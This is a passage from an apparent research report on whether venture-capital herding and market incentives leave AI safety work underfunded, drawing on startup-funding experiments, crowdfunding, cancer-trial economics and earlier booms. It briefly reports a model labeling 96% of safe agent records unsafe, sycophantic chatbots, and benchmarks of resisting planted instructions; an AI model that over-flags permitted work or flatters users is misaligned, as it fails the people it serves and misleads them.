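Without randomization, the researchers would have greatly overestimated how much investors cared about growth. Fast-growing startups probably also have better ideas, so some of the apparent effect of growth would have come from the ideas. The same problem affects any study that relies on ordinary records of venture deals.

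On average, only the founders' backgrounds clearly made a difference. Investors did not click significantly more often when they learned that someone notable had already invested, which is evidence against simple copying. Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws (2017) reached the same conclusion in the published version.

However, the investors who had never made an investment before, about 18% of the total, responded to all three items, including the names of current investors. The researchers suggest that they may have been less sure of their ability to judge a team, which would make it rational to rely more on outside signals. The theory of information cascades would predict this behavior.

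The experiment has several limits as a test of herding among venture capitalists:

- It measured clicks, and investors could still have been swayed by one another later. Anyone who clicked would see the startup's full profile, where companies could list their current investors. Bernstein told Stanford's business school magazine that an early-stage investor may see 1,000 business plans a year, hold 50 meetings and make two investments, and that the experiment was about "the initial filtering process" (Zimmerman (2015), in *Shai Bernstein*).
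- Every email included the amount raised so far. Even investors who saw nothing about the current backers could therefore tell whether other people had put money in.
- A real effect may have been too small to detect. An increase of 1.0 point on a rate of 16.5% is a rise of about 6%, which could matter if it happened at every stage of a decision.
- Angels investing their own money don't have limited partners to impress, so the experiment is a poor test of reputational herding.

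The clicks did matter, though. Investors who clicked were more likely to go on to invest, by roughly three to six percentage points.

Another AngelList experiment suggests that following a famous investor can make sense even if the investor's choice reveals nothing about the startup. In *Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors' Reputation?*, Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues randomly varied whether job seekers were told that a startup had a top-tier investor and whether they were told it had raised money recently. Job seekers were significantly more interested in the same startup when they learned it had a top-tier investor, while news of recent funding had no effect. If a well-known backer makes it easier to hire good people, the startup becomes a better investment once that backer has joined. A second investor who then changes her mind is responding to that improvement, though she appears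 to be copying.

### People who can watch each other lend

Crowdfunding websites are useful for studying copying because they record every contribution in order and let participants see recent ones. In *Understanding (Ir)rational Herding Online*, Dambanemuya, Wachs and Horvát (2023) studied Prosper, a US website where individuals lend small amounts to strangers. They analysed about 3.6 million contributions to 27,624 loans between 2005 and 2008.

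By default, the page for each loan displayed the five most recent contributions. The researchers measured whether lenders tended to choose amounts similar to these, on a scale from −1 (they did the opposite) to 1 (they copied exactly). The median loan scored −0.005, so the typical loan showed no sign of copying, but some loans scored as high as 0.8. Copying did not in itself lead to good or bad results, but the group tended to choose well when the lenders being copied had a good record of picking loans that borrowers repaid.

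This doesn't conflict with the example of Ann, whose impressions were only slightly better than everyone else's. A leader who is much better informed is worth following, but such leaders are probably rare in venture capital.

Prosper lenders might choose similar amounts for reasons other than copying, such as a liking for round numbers, so the measure doesn't prove that they copy each other. Loans are also easier to judge than startups, since the borrower has a credit record and either repays or doesn't. Dambanemuya and colleagues review other research on crowdfunding, which has had mixed results. Several studies found that early contributions attracted more, while others found that small early contributions put people off, perhaps because they suggested that earlier contributors had doubts. One study found that when the crowd seemed enthusiastic, novices put nearly three times as much money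 as experts into a poor-quality venture. As in the AngelList experiment, the least experienced people relied most on others.

### Is there a direct test for AI?

Herding is hard to test for in AI startups because investors have such strong reasons in common to back them. In *Do AI startups receive systematically higher funding than non-AI startups?*, Sudarmaji (2026) compared 1,156 AI startups with 1,694 others. The average size of the latest funding round was almost the same, at $115.2 million for AI startups and $118.0 million for the rest. The difference remained insignificant after adjusting for each company's age, number of employees, market and industry. Sudarmaji concludes that the AI label no longer brings in extra money.

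The result is not convincing. The data come from Kaggle, a dataset-sharing website, and include about as many companies going public as companies raising their first round, although only a small minority of startups ever go public. The breakdown by stage also adds up to 924 AI startups instead of 1,156. Even with perfect data, round sizes would be weak evidence about herding, because investors copying one another into AI might simply fund many more AI rounds of ordinary size.

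Repeating the AngelList experiment with professional venture investors and AI startups would be a better test. Records of the startups that venture firms turned down would also help, since a researcher could check whether firms changed their minds after a well-known rival invested.

### Do investors' own AI tools make their choices more alike?

Venture firms have begun to use AI to find and assess startups, which could affect how similar their choices are. For *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital* (2026), Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues interviewed 30 people between May and December 2025 at firms that make substantial use of these tools, mostly in Europe and North America.

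The firms use software to watch for early signs that a startup is doing well, such as a burst of hiring, more website visitors, or activity on GitHub, where programmers share code. One firm's system goes through about a thousand startups a week and picks out a few dozen. An interviewee at another firm estimated that only the top 5% to 7% of teams get a partner's direct attention.

Many firms buy their data from the same few suppliers, so they receive the same alerts at about the same time, and their lists of promising startups overlap. This is common-cause clustering, with the software as the common cause. Some founders now fill their websites and profiles with words they think the software looks for, which may make startups seem more alike than they are.

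But some firms copy other investors by design. Several score founders partly on whether highly regarded investors have backed them. One fund ignores information about the founders and relies on the past results of the startup's earlier investors. It has no investment committee, and it invests only when several AI models agree and another firm is leading the round.

Hellmann and colleagues also found a more traditional kind of following. When a famous firm leads an early round, smaller firms often take this as proof that it has checked the company carefully, and hope to buy the remaining shares. This is the clearest account of copying among professional venture investors, although it comes from a few interviews.

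AI tools may also steer investors toward the same kinds of startup. Hellmann and colleagues describe a study by Bonelli (2025), who found that venture firms that adopted AI shifted their money toward startups resembling past successes. These firms became better at predicting common outcomes, such as whether a startup would raise another round, but they were significantly worse at spotting companies that would make breakthroughs. They also gave less money to innovative startups with a small chance of enormous success.

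This is probably because software learns from past examples, and there are many more examples of startups that raised a second round than of startups that changed an industry, which can take ten years to recognize. Predicting which startups will raise another round also means predicting what other investors will like. Firms that use AI this way may therefore get better at anticipating other investors without getting better at judging companies. If their software learns from the same history, they will probably overlook the same startups.

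Newer language models may not have quite the same weakness, since they can easily produce unconventional arguments for a startup. Hellmann and colleagues doubt this will help much, because the models still can't identify which of many odd ideas is worth funding.

However, they do not expect all venture firms to end up with the same strategy. Large firms are building their own systems, while specialists use AI to search particular industries or regions that general tools cover badly. Some investors avoid popular rounds because they think the prices are too high. Others set their filters loosely, accepting more bad suggestions so as not to miss an unusual company. In almost all the firms, people still make the final decision.

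A firm's voting rules can also protect unusual choices. Some firms let one partner make an early-stage investment even if most of the others disagree, a practice Malenko and others have studied. This may do more to prevent copying than any change to the software, but it works only if the partner has formed an independent opinion.

Interviews are not a good way to measure how much investors copy each other. The people in this study worked at firms unusually keen on AI, and venture capitalists have an obvious interest in saying their own judgment still matters.

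### How much copying is there?

It is well established that venture investors cluster, and that they pay more for startups when their funds have more money, regardless of the startups' prospects. Some investors probably also copy others, especially beginners and small firms that wait for a famous firm to invest first. Experienced specialists seem to respond mostly to real changes in the industries they know. But they also have reason to care what later investors will want, and none of the evidence shows how often this leads them to turn down a startup they would otherwise have backed.

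The amount of money involved matters as well as the number of investors. The 50 largest venture firms raised more than half of all venture capital between 2014 and 2018, according to Janeway and colleagues. If small firms do most of the copying, it could be very common and still account for a minority of the money. It would still add to the large firms' influence, because their choices would also direct other firms' money. No one knows how much of the money going into AI follows this pattern.

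## Why might a herd favor fast deployment over safety work?

Copying alone can't explain why investors would prefer new capabilities to safety work, since they would follow early investors into AI security just as readily. Something else has to make the first few investors lean toward capabilities, and it might leave safety work short of money even if investors ignored each other.

### Evidence that arrives early

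Suppose a coding agent and a tool for catching dangerous behavior in AI systems each have a 50% chance of working, and each would create 10 units of value if it did. Each needs a small first funding round to pay for a trial, then a second round of 7 units. The second-round investors can expect to break even only if they are at least 70% sure the product works.

The trial is right 80% of the time for the coding agent but only 60% of the time for the safety tool. A good result will make investors 80% sure of the agent, which is enough for them to fund it, but only 60% sure of the tool, which is not. After a bad result, they will turn down either one. Nobody has a reason to fund the safety tool's first round, because no trial result can get it a second.

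More trials would help investors judge the safety tool. They would be 69% sure it works after two good results in a row and 77% sure after three. But someone would have to pay for all three trials, and a safety tool that works has only a 22% chance of passing three in a row, compared with an 80% chance for a working coding agent to pass the one trial it needs.

The investors in this example aren't copying each other, because the 70% threshold comes from the cost of the second round and would also apply to a single investor who paid for both rounds. Financing risk causes herding when someone knows more than the trial shows, because other investors' opinions then begin to matter. Suppose an early investor has used the safety tool for months and is 85% sure that it works. She would expect to gain 1.5 units, less the cost of the first round, if she could pay for both rounds, but she will turn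 the tool down if she has to rely on people who have seen only the trial to fund the second.

The 80% and 60% are invented, but there are good reasons to expect a gap. Developers can test a coding agent in bulk. To have an 80% chance of noticing that a new version completes 70% of its tasks instead of 60%, they need to run each version on about 350 tasks. A tool that prevents data leaks succeeds when nothing happens. If it cuts a company's chance of a leak from 2% a year to 1%, researchers would have to follow about 2,300 companies with the tool and 2,300 without it for a year to have the same chance of noticing. (Both figures use the usual 5% standard of statistical significance.)

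Investors also look at sales, which can grow very quickly for software that customers can start using at once. *In 2025 so far, 40% of VC exit value stems from AI* (Garfinkle, 2025) quotes Kyle Stanford, who directs US venture research at the data company PitchBook, as saying that AI offered the "easy and fast deployment that can drive hyper scaling". But a company can install a filter for malicious prompts about as quickly as it can install a coding agent, and investors can track the filter's monthly sales just as easily. A focus on early revenue therefore disadvantages safety work only when that work takes a long time to sell.

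### Slow projects and short funds

The typical startup's journey now takes longer than the ten-year life of a standard venture fund, according to *Venture-Backed Founders Should Expect a Decade-Long Journey* (Walker, 2026). A fund's closing date seems to influence which companies its managers choose. *Investor Horizon and the Life Cycle of Innovative Firms* (Barrot, 2014) examines 3,435 funds that invested between 1980 and 2010. Compared with funds in their first three years, older funds chose companies that were 3.5 years older and had already raised more rounds. Corporate funds, and "evergreen" funds that reinvest their proceeds instead of closing, showed no such pattern.

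Limited partners' patience also affects how venture firms invest. Li, Liu and Xu studied this in *The Impact of Patient Capital* (March 2026 draft), using a 2014 reform in China that let insurance companies invest in venture funds raised in yuan. Insurers are less likely than other limited partners to sell their stakes early. Many venture firms ran both yuan and dollar funds, and the reform affected only the yuan funds, so the researchers could compare funds with the same managers. They reported that the yuan funds began to back companies that were 1.2 years younger and held their investments about nine months longer. The rate at which the yuan funds took companies public or sold them rose by 55% relative to the dollar funds, and their companies' patents rose by 69%.

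A fund with no rivals would still have a deadline, so this pressure doesn't depend on herding. It also affects slow projects of every kind. A fund in its seventh year would probably avoid a household robot that needs eight more years of development, but might buy shares in an AI security company that already has customers. Barrot also found that deadlines mattered less in hot markets, so they may influence AI investment less now than they would in a slump.

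#### What happened with cancer drugs

The best evidence that delay distorts research comes from medicine. A company that wants to sell a cancer drug usually has to show that it helps patients live longer, which takes much more time when the patients would otherwise have lived for years. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compares two trials of prostate cancer treatments. A private company funded the 3-year trial for advanced cancer, and the US National Cancer Institute funded the 18-year trial for early-stage cancer.

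The three economists collected data on cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. Nearly 12,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had spread through the body, who had about a 10% chance of surviving five years. Just over 6,000 enrolled patients whose cancer had not spread, who had about a 70% chance. Fewer than 500 aimed to prevent cancer.

The economists tested whether scientists simply had better ideas for treating advanced cancer by looking at cancers for which regulators accept evidence other than survival, so that trials can finish sooner. For these cancers, companies and other funders did not neglect the patients who lived longer, which suggests that the neglect elsewhere came from the longer wait for results. The neglect was also worse in privately funded trials than in public ones. The economists estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because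 of the longer delays, a loss worth $89 billion at $100,000 a year.

Their model has one representative company, so there is nobody for it to copy. The company develops a drug if its expected profits exceed the cost, while society would want it to do so whenever the expected benefits exceed the cost. Delay reduces both, but it reduces profits faster, for two reasons:

- **Patents run out.** A 20-year patent usually starts when a company invents a drug, not when it begins to sell it. If each year's benefits are worth 5% less than the year before's, a company whose trial takes 3 years has patent protection for 58% of the drug's total worth. A company whose trial takes 18 years has it for only 10%.
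- **Companies may be too impatient.** Suppose a company discounts each year of waiting by 10% more than society would. Five extra years of waiting then cut its incentive by a further 41%, relative to the benefit to society.

Budish and colleagues could not tell how much of the distortion in cancer research came from impatience and how much came from patents. This matters for AI because software companies rely much less on patents than drug companies do. Impatience could slow long-term safety research in the same way, but the cancer figures may overstate how much.

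### Benefits that other people receive

Now suppose that investors have perfect evidence that both the coding agent and the safety tool work. The agent's maker can charge its customers for all 10 units of value. The safety tool also creates 10 units, but 7 of them go to people who aren't customers, such as members of the public whose data would otherwise have leaked, so its maker can charge for only 3. An investor who pays 7 units for the second round would lose 4. Society would gain 3 units from the tool, but investors would refuse to fund it even if they decided independently and their funds lasted longer.

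Most inventors capture only part of the value they create. Budish and colleagues cite estimates that drug companies capture between 2% and 20%. This share varies between projects, which distorts the choice between them. At the extreme, no company would pay for an expensive trial to test whether an exercise routine prevents heart disease, since anyone could use the answer for free. Published alignment research has the same problem, because every AI developer can use a better training method, including those that didn't help pay for it.

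Bryan and Lemus (2017) reach a similar conclusion in *The direction of innovation*, using a general model of research. Companies take on difficult inventions when they can keep more of the social value, and they also race toward projects that are easy but less valuable. Patents and prizes may fail to correct this because they reward what people invented, regardless of what they could have invented instead.

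In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2023) argues that markets are good at trying out new methods but can still push technology in the wrong direction. Companies that don't pay for the damage done by carbon emissions will do too much research on fossil fuels. High profit margins can also attract too much research, which he suggests favors cures over prevention in medicine. By his rough estimates, the losses in industrial automation, health care and energy are substantial.

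Acemoglu's worry about AI concerns automation rather than safety. He thinks many researchers most admire systems that match human performance, which leads them to automate jobs instead of building tools that help workers. Researchers can follow fashions too, then, and investors may simply be funding what researchers are keen to build. He left these fashions out of his estimates because it is hard to determine objectively whether enthusiasm for a topic is a "fad". He focused instead on social costs and profit margins, which economists can at least try to measure and which don't depend on herding.

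### Quality that buyers can't check

Regulators made research on some slow-growing cancers more attractive by accepting evidence that was available sooner. Safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of how AI systems behave, could make AI safety work more attractive in the same way if buyers could trust the scores.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, models read records of agents at work and label each safe or unsafe. The main score combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, although they could all partly tell safe records from unsafe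 ones. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly labeled 97% of the safe records but scored only 0.702.

The benchmarks also produced very different rankings. Among 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B did best on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Yet it wrongly labeled 96% of R-Judge's safe records as unsafe, and it was second worst at resisting planted instructions. It was also one of the least knowledgeable models tested, and may sometimes have failed to do harm because it couldn't manage the task. Wang and colleagues point out that the benchmarks measure different things, so they needn't agree. But a customer who sees one number labeled "safety" may not know which one it measures.

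Other benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) scored 26 chat models on general capability, using standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and then checked how closely the models' safety results followed those scores. A correlation of 100% would mean that a benchmark ranked the models in the same order as general capability. A negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

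| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text adventure games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user | −67% |

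A startup that raises a model's ETHICS score may have achieved little that the next, more capable model wouldn't achieve anyway, while one that reduces sycophancy has probably made an improvement that greater capability alone wouldn't bring. Only a careful buyer would know the difference. Ren and colleagues call presenting capability gains as safety gains "safetywashing."

If buyers can't tell good safety tools from bad ones, the good ones may disappear. Suppose half of the safety tools on the market are useless, and the rest are worth $10,000 to a customer and cost $6,000 to supply. Customers who can't tell them apart will pay at most $5,000, so the companies with working tools will lose money on every sale. This can happen without herding among investors, but the difficulty of judging tools gives both customers and investors a reason to copy others. People who can't judge a tool themselves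 may look at which well-known companies have bought it.

### Too few customers

Some safety work has only a handful of possible customers. Suppose ten companies train the most advanced AI models, and each would pay $5 million a year for a tool that shows what happens inside them. If half of them decide to build their own, the startup's sales can't exceed $25 million a year. At ten times its annual sales, it would be worth $250 million, and a venture fund with a 15% stake would receive $37.5 million. That is a good result for an ordinary business, but the $100 million fund described earlier needs $350 million from its investments. To invest, a partner would have to choose the safety startup over companies that might sell for billions.

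Large AI developers also employ many of the people best able to build safety tools, so they can bargain hard even when they buy them. This problem doesn't require herding either. It applies mainly to alignment research and the tools closest to it, since thousands of companies use AI agents and could buy products that secure or test them.

### Crowding without copying

Even if safety work had none of these disadvantages, too many people might still rush into the most attractive field. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) show this in *On the Direction of Innovation*, using a model with no copying in which inventors collect the full social value of their work.

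In a simple example, two researchers each choose between two problems, one worth 9 units if solved and the other worth 6. A researcher working alone has a 50% chance of solving either one. If both choose the same problem, there is a 75% chance that at least one of them solves it. If both choose the more valuable problem, they can expect 6.75 units in total, or 3.375 each. Neither switches, because a researcher who did could expect only 3. Yet if they split up, they could expect 7.5 units in total.

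Both researchers know the same facts and neither is following the other, so this is common-cause clustering rather than herding. It is still wasteful, because each researcher ignores the harm she does to the other's chance of winning. Hopenhayn and Squintani mention the dot-com bubble as a possible case of this kind of overcrowding.

Rivalry can also make people choose quicker projects. *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) gives the example of a pandemic in which a vaccine is worth 10 units and a treatment 6, but whichever comes second is worth half as much. Inventing the vaccine first is better for everyone, since the two are then worth 13 units in total instead of 11.

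Competition can change whether a company starts with the vaccine or the treatment. Suppose one company would need ten months on average to invent the vaccine and four to invent the treatment, and a payoff loses 1% of its value with each month of waiting. A company with no rivals would start with the vaccine, for an expected payoff of 11.7 instead of 10.1. If two companies both start with the vaccine, each can expect 6.16, but either could expect 6.23 by switching to the treatment, so at least one will be tempted away from the better plan. With more companies, each can expect less from whatever comes second, so the temptation grows.

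Bryan and colleagues estimated this effect from the projects companies chose in the first half of 2020. In their model, 74% more companies would have worked on Covid vaccines if a planner had chosen projects to do the most good for society. Most of this gap existed because companies capture only part of a vaccine's value, but a small part remained even when the economists assumed companies captured all of it.

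An AI agent that a company can release this month may compete for customers with a more dependable one that takes a year. If the quick one takes most of the customers, the dependable one will be worth less when it arrives.

### The case that safety sells

Some safety work doesn't have these disadvantages and is easy to sell, because the customer suffers when the system fails. The agent described earlier finished 36% of its 20-step jobs, and 82% after its developers fixed the most common errors. If a finished job is worth $10 and each attempt costs $3, the agent earned about $0.58 per attempt before the improvement and $5.18 after it. A company that attempts a million jobs a year should be willing to pay up to $4.6 million a year for a tool that made this improvement, and the seller could easily charge for most of that value.

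Apart, an AI safety research organization, argues in *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it* that safety researchers make too little use of commercial markets. The post lists many things companies might buy, including protection against misuse, monitoring, compliance audits and better alignment with what users want. It also compares the money going into AI development with the much smaller sum going into AI safety. One reader objected that the development figure must include a great deal of work on reliability, security and monitoring. The author agreed and said that commercial AI developers already gave reliability and security a healthy amount of attention.

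Alignment research has also improved products such as ChatGPT, so AI developers had good reason to pay for it. MT-Bench scores correlate with general capability, since people tend to prefer answers from more capable models. A company that tries to please its users will therefore fund this kind of alignment without encouragement.

Whether investors are neglecting safety tools depends partly on whether safety improves by itself as models become more capable. If it does, a safety startup may have little to sell. The evidence is mixed. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on long tasks that involve operating a computer, found that more capable agents were generally safer, though many could still be led into unsafe plans. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models deal with human-rights situations, found almost no improvement in safety within two leading families of models. Claude Opus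 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on safety.

Reliability also seems to lag behind. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that larger models were generally safer and better at judging their own confidence, but often less consistent from one attempt to the next. Customers want consistency, so this gap could be a good business opportunity, but their demand hasn't been enough to close it so far.

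The commercial argument for safety work is strongest for reliability and AI security tools, where the customer is usually the one who benefits. It is weaker when a harm falls on other people or when customers don't notice it. For example, a user may enjoy a chatbot's constant agreement and never complain. Even Apart advises founders of safety companies to take investment late so that they can keep control, and warns that research may otherwise drift toward less useful work.

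### What copying adds

Copying can turn a modest preference into a very lopsided one. Suppose that, for the reasons above, deployment is the better investment for anyone who wants a profit, and that 70% of investors would see this if they decided alone, while the other 30% would choose safety. If they decide one after another, as in the cascade model, there is a 75% chance that nearly all of them fund deployment, leaving almost nothing for safety, and a 25% chance that nearly all fund safety. Safety's average share falls only from 30% to 25%.

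If investors follow one another into a field, many rival companies will start at about the same time, and the pandemic example suggests that each will then have more reason to choose the quickest project. But a startup with a slow, unusual idea for making AI safer might find it easier to raise money during a boom than after one, because financing risk is lower and fund deadlines seem to matter less.

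A herd's neglect of safety may also outlast its enthusiasm for deployment. Investors who crowd into coding agents by mistake will eventually see disappointing sales. But if they avoid safety tools by mistake, few companies will build any, so there will be few results to change their minds. Public news can end a cascade, and a widely reported accident might end this one. Investors would then probably rush to fund whatever seemed likely to have prevented that accident, even if other safety work would do more good.

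## What did earlier venture booms fund, and what did they neglect?

Two large patent studies suggest that startups funded during booms are more original than those funded in quiet years, which is evidence against the idea that boom investors mostly fund copies of whatever is already popular. The history of particular booms is less encouraging, especially for work that takes a long time or mainly benefits people who don't pay for it.

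### Are startups less original in a boom?

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, followed 12,285 US startups that received their first early-stage funding between 1985 and 2004 and checked their outcomes at the end of 2010. They measured how hot the market was by counting the startups first funded in each quarter. The table compares the busier half of the quarters with the quieter half.

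| | First funded in a busy quarter | First funded in a quiet quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Failed outright | 32% | 18% |
| Listed on the stock market | 10% | 13% |
| Average value at listing | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents filed in the first three years (listed companies) | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent within three years (listed companies) | 8.4 | 5.5 |

The first two rows show that startups funded in busy quarters failed more often and listed less often than those funded in quiet quarters. But the ones that did list were worth nearly twice as much. Multiplying the chance of listing by the average value gives about $38 million for each startup funded in a busy quarter and $26 million for each one funded in a quiet quarter.

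These raw averages overstate how well companies funded in booms did, because many of them listed when share prices were very high. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf therefore compared companies from the same industry that listed in the same year, allowing for their age, revenue and total funding. Companies funded in a fairly busy quarter (the 75th percentile) were still worth about $54 million more at listing than those funded in a fairly quiet one (the 25th). In a similar comparison, the chance of failure was 35% for startups funded in the busier quarter and 20% for those funded in the quieter one. When they left out startups funded in the dot-com years of 1998 to 2000, the difference in value hardly changed, but the difference in failure fell by more than half.

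Exciting technologies may simply have attracted more money and also been riskier. To test this, the two economists borrowed a method from Gompers and Lerner's study of prices. They used the money that buyout funds had raised one to two years earlier to isolate inflows that startups had not caused. The results held, and the estimated effect on value more than doubled.

In busy quarters, the same investors also chose younger companies and shared deals with fewer partners, which makes sense if they were less worried about financing risk. Among investors with at least five deals in the previous two years, the successes from hot markets were clearly bigger. Less experienced investors had about as many extra failures as this group, but their successes were not clearly bigger. If copying does harm in a boom, one would expect to find it among these less experienced investors, although poor judgment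 would produce the same result.

Rhodes-Kropf told Mayor in *Radical innovation needs a 'hot market.' So now what?* that in hot times "everything that would have been funded before gets funded", along with more radical projects. If so, a boom in one field need not take money from another. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf have therefore urged caution about policies meant to dampen booms.

*How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?* (Howell, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) compared patents filed in recessions with those filed in normal times, using 2.68 million patents issued to US firms between 1976 and 2017. In normal times, a patent from an early-stage venture-backed startup was about three times as likely as other patents to be among the most-cited 1% of those filed that month, but in recessions it was only about twice as likely. In recessions, these startups' patents were also less likely to combine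 ideas from an unusually wide range of fields or to cite an unusually large amount of academic research. Later-stage companies showed no such decline.

The number of early-stage deals fell by about 30% in recessions, while late-stage deals barely changed. Investors seem to have chosen less inventive companies, since Howell and colleagues found no sign that individual companies became less inventive. Patent quality didn't decline among startups that had raised money in the six months before a recession and so probably had cash to spare. Deals also fell by similar proportions in most industries, even though demand for new drugs depends much less on the economy than demand for consumer goods does. Both findings suggest that investors were holding on to their money, although worse opportunities may have played some part.

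These results make it hard to argue that booms produce only copies, but they are compatible with a lot of copying. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf had patent data only for companies that went public, about one in ten, so imitators that closed early would appear in their data only as failures. A boom could fund a few very original companies and many imitators at the same time.

Patents also cannot show whether a boom makes technology safer. A patent indicates that an idea is new, and its citations suggest that other inventors found it useful. A method that lets an AI agent take more actions without asking permission could earn as many citations as a method that stops it from deleting a customer's files. Alignment researchers usually publish their work as papers and may never file a patent. The recession findings do give some reason for concern about safety, because young startups that draw heavily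 on academic research seem to lose most when money becomes scarce. Any startup built around alignment research would be one of them.

### Disk drives

Stevenson and Sahlman, in *Capital Market Myopia*, used the disk drive boom of the early 1980s to describe how investments that each seem sensible can together be a "prescription for disaster". If nineteen investors each expect their company to win a tenth of the market, together they are counting on 190% of it. This can happen without copying, if each investor ignores what the others are doing. Stevenson and Sahlman argued that investors should have known the valuations were absurd.

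Investors in the disk drive boom funded too many companies making similar products. Of the 138 firms known to have entered the industry between 1956 and 1990, 103 failed and six more were absorbed by other companies. Yet by 1990 the industry had sales of $15 billion, and new firms had led four of its six product generations. So some of the money that looked wasted in 1984 probably paid for useful experiments.

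It is harder to say what the boom left out, because nobody kept a list of the companies that investors turned down. The clearest losers were the computer hardware startups that needed money just after the crash, when investors were avoiding the whole field. Drive reliability was probably not neglected, because the buyers were computer manufacturers, whose customers would soon complain if their machines lost data.

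Stevenson and Sahlman also worried about what the episode meant for American competitiveness. *Capital Market Excesses and Competitive Strength* (Bygrave, Lange and colleagues, 2000) revisited that concern fifteen years later. Two of the three companies that still make hard disk drives, Seagate and Western Digital, began in California.

### The internet and telecoms

In the late 1990s, many investors believed that the first internet company to grow large in a market would continue to dominate it, so they paid startups to grow as fast as possible. The online grocer Webvan spent hundreds of millions of dollars on warehouses and delivery vans before it had enough customers to need them, and it went bankrupt in 2001.

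Some researchers argue that this strategy led to too few internet companies. A founder with a plan for a modest business, such as a website for one hobby or trade, may have seen no point in competing with a heavily funded rival. The internet companies that did start in those years survived at a surprisingly high rate, which would make sense if there had been room for more. If so, herding on a strategy can narrow a field even as investment in it grows. Biotechnology startups also lost funding from investors who had suffered heavy losses on internet companies.

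Many venture funds got out before the worst of the crash. Janeway and colleagues cite research showing that venture funds paid out over $20 billion to their partners in the first quarter of 2000, more than five times as much as in the third quarter of 1999. People who bought the shares on the stock market took much of the loss. The same review describes a study by Goldfarb and Kirsch of 58 technologies over 150 years, which found that speculative bubbles needed uncertainty about what a technology was worth, a way for ordinary people to buy in, and a simple story about the future that investors shared.

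Telecom companies built far more fiber-optic cable than their customers needed, mostly with money from lenders and the stock market. Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, but the cable stayed in the ground, and later internet companies could use it cheaply. Amazon and Google survived the crash.

Online security businesses did well when customers insisted on protection. VeriSign sold the certificates that let a web browser confirm that a shop's website was genuine, and customers would not type in their card numbers without that kind of assurance. By 2000, the company was valuable enough to buy Network Solutions, which registered website names, for about $21 billion in shares. Security got less attention in ordinary software, which buyers had for years mostly chosen for its features. In 2001, the Code Red and Nimda worms spread through flaws in Microsoft's products and infected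 hundreds of thousands of computers. In January 2002, Bill Gates told Microsoft's employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features. The improvement came from a large, established company whose customers were angry.

### Clean energy

Venture firms put more than $25 billion into clean energy startups between 2006 and 2011 and lost over half of it, according to *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan, 2016). Investors had plenty of reasons to be interested without copying one another. Gasoline prices had roughly quadrupled in ten years, Congress had passed new tax credits, and several solar companies had listed at high prices. Investors also shared a good deal of enthusiasm. John Doerr of the venture firm Kleiner Perkins said in 2007 that going green was "bigger than the Internet".

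Gaddy and colleagues estimated what the investors in each startup's first main venture round got back. The results varied greatly by type of company.

| Type of clean energy company | Returned for each dollar invested |
|---|---|
| Software, including devices that depend on it | about $3.50 |
| Financing and building projects with proven technology | 25 cents |
| Other, such as recycling and energy audits | 20 cents |
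| New materials, chemicals and processes | 17 cents |
| New combinations of existing hardware | 5 cents |

These are rough estimates. About 90% of the companies had neither closed nor found a buyer, so the researchers counted a company as dead if it had raised no money for three years. They also assumed that the first investors owned 12% of each company at the end. The software figure depends heavily on Nest, a thermostat maker that Google bought for $3.2 billion. Clean energy companies first funded in 2010 returned 45% a year with Nest included and lost 23% a year without it.

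Gaddy and colleagues think that most of these clean energy startups were a bad match for venture capital. A startup with a new kind of solar cell needed a factory before it knew whether the cell would sell, and then had to compete on price with ordinary silicon panels, which were quickly getting cheaper. Large energy companies rarely bought such startups, whereas drug companies often buy small firms with a promising treatment. The difference was modest, with fewer than 4% of clean energy startups finding a buyer on good terms, compared with 6% of medical ones. After 2010, investors moved their remaining money toward software and project finance and neglected companies developing new materials and processes, which Gaddy and colleagues consider essential to changing the world's energy systems.

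van den Heuvel and Popp (2022), in *The Role of Venture Capital and Governments in Clean Energy*, doubt that cost and delay were the main problem. Using records of 149,358 US companies that started between 2000 and 2020, they looked at clean energy startups whose products were largely digital. After their first main round, the digital startups that eventually succeeded had raised an average of $50 million, about half as much as the others. They did as well as other software companies for a while, but those funded after 2014 did as badly as the rest of the clean energy industry. Successful biotechnology startups, meanwhile, had needed $80 million, nearly as much as clean energy hardware companies, and venture investors continued to do well in that field.

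Van den Heuvel and Popp blame weak demand. Electricity from a solar panel is no different from electricity from a coal plant, and the buyer doesn't pay for the pollution that coal causes, so few customers will pay more for the clean kind. Investors had hoped for a law that would put a price on carbon emissions. In January 2010, the Republican Scott Brown unexpectedly won a special Senate election in Massachusetts, which left the Democrats without the 60 votes they needed to pass one. Van den Heuvel and Popp compared venture investment just before and just after the election, and found that investors became significantly less willing to fund clean energy startups.

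The election is a clever test because it had nothing to do with any startup's quality. But the Copenhagen climate summit had failed a month earlier, and cheap natural gas and Chinese solar panels were hurting American energy startups at the time. Comparing clean energy with other industries removes the effects of the financial crisis, but it can't fully separate the election from other bad news about energy.

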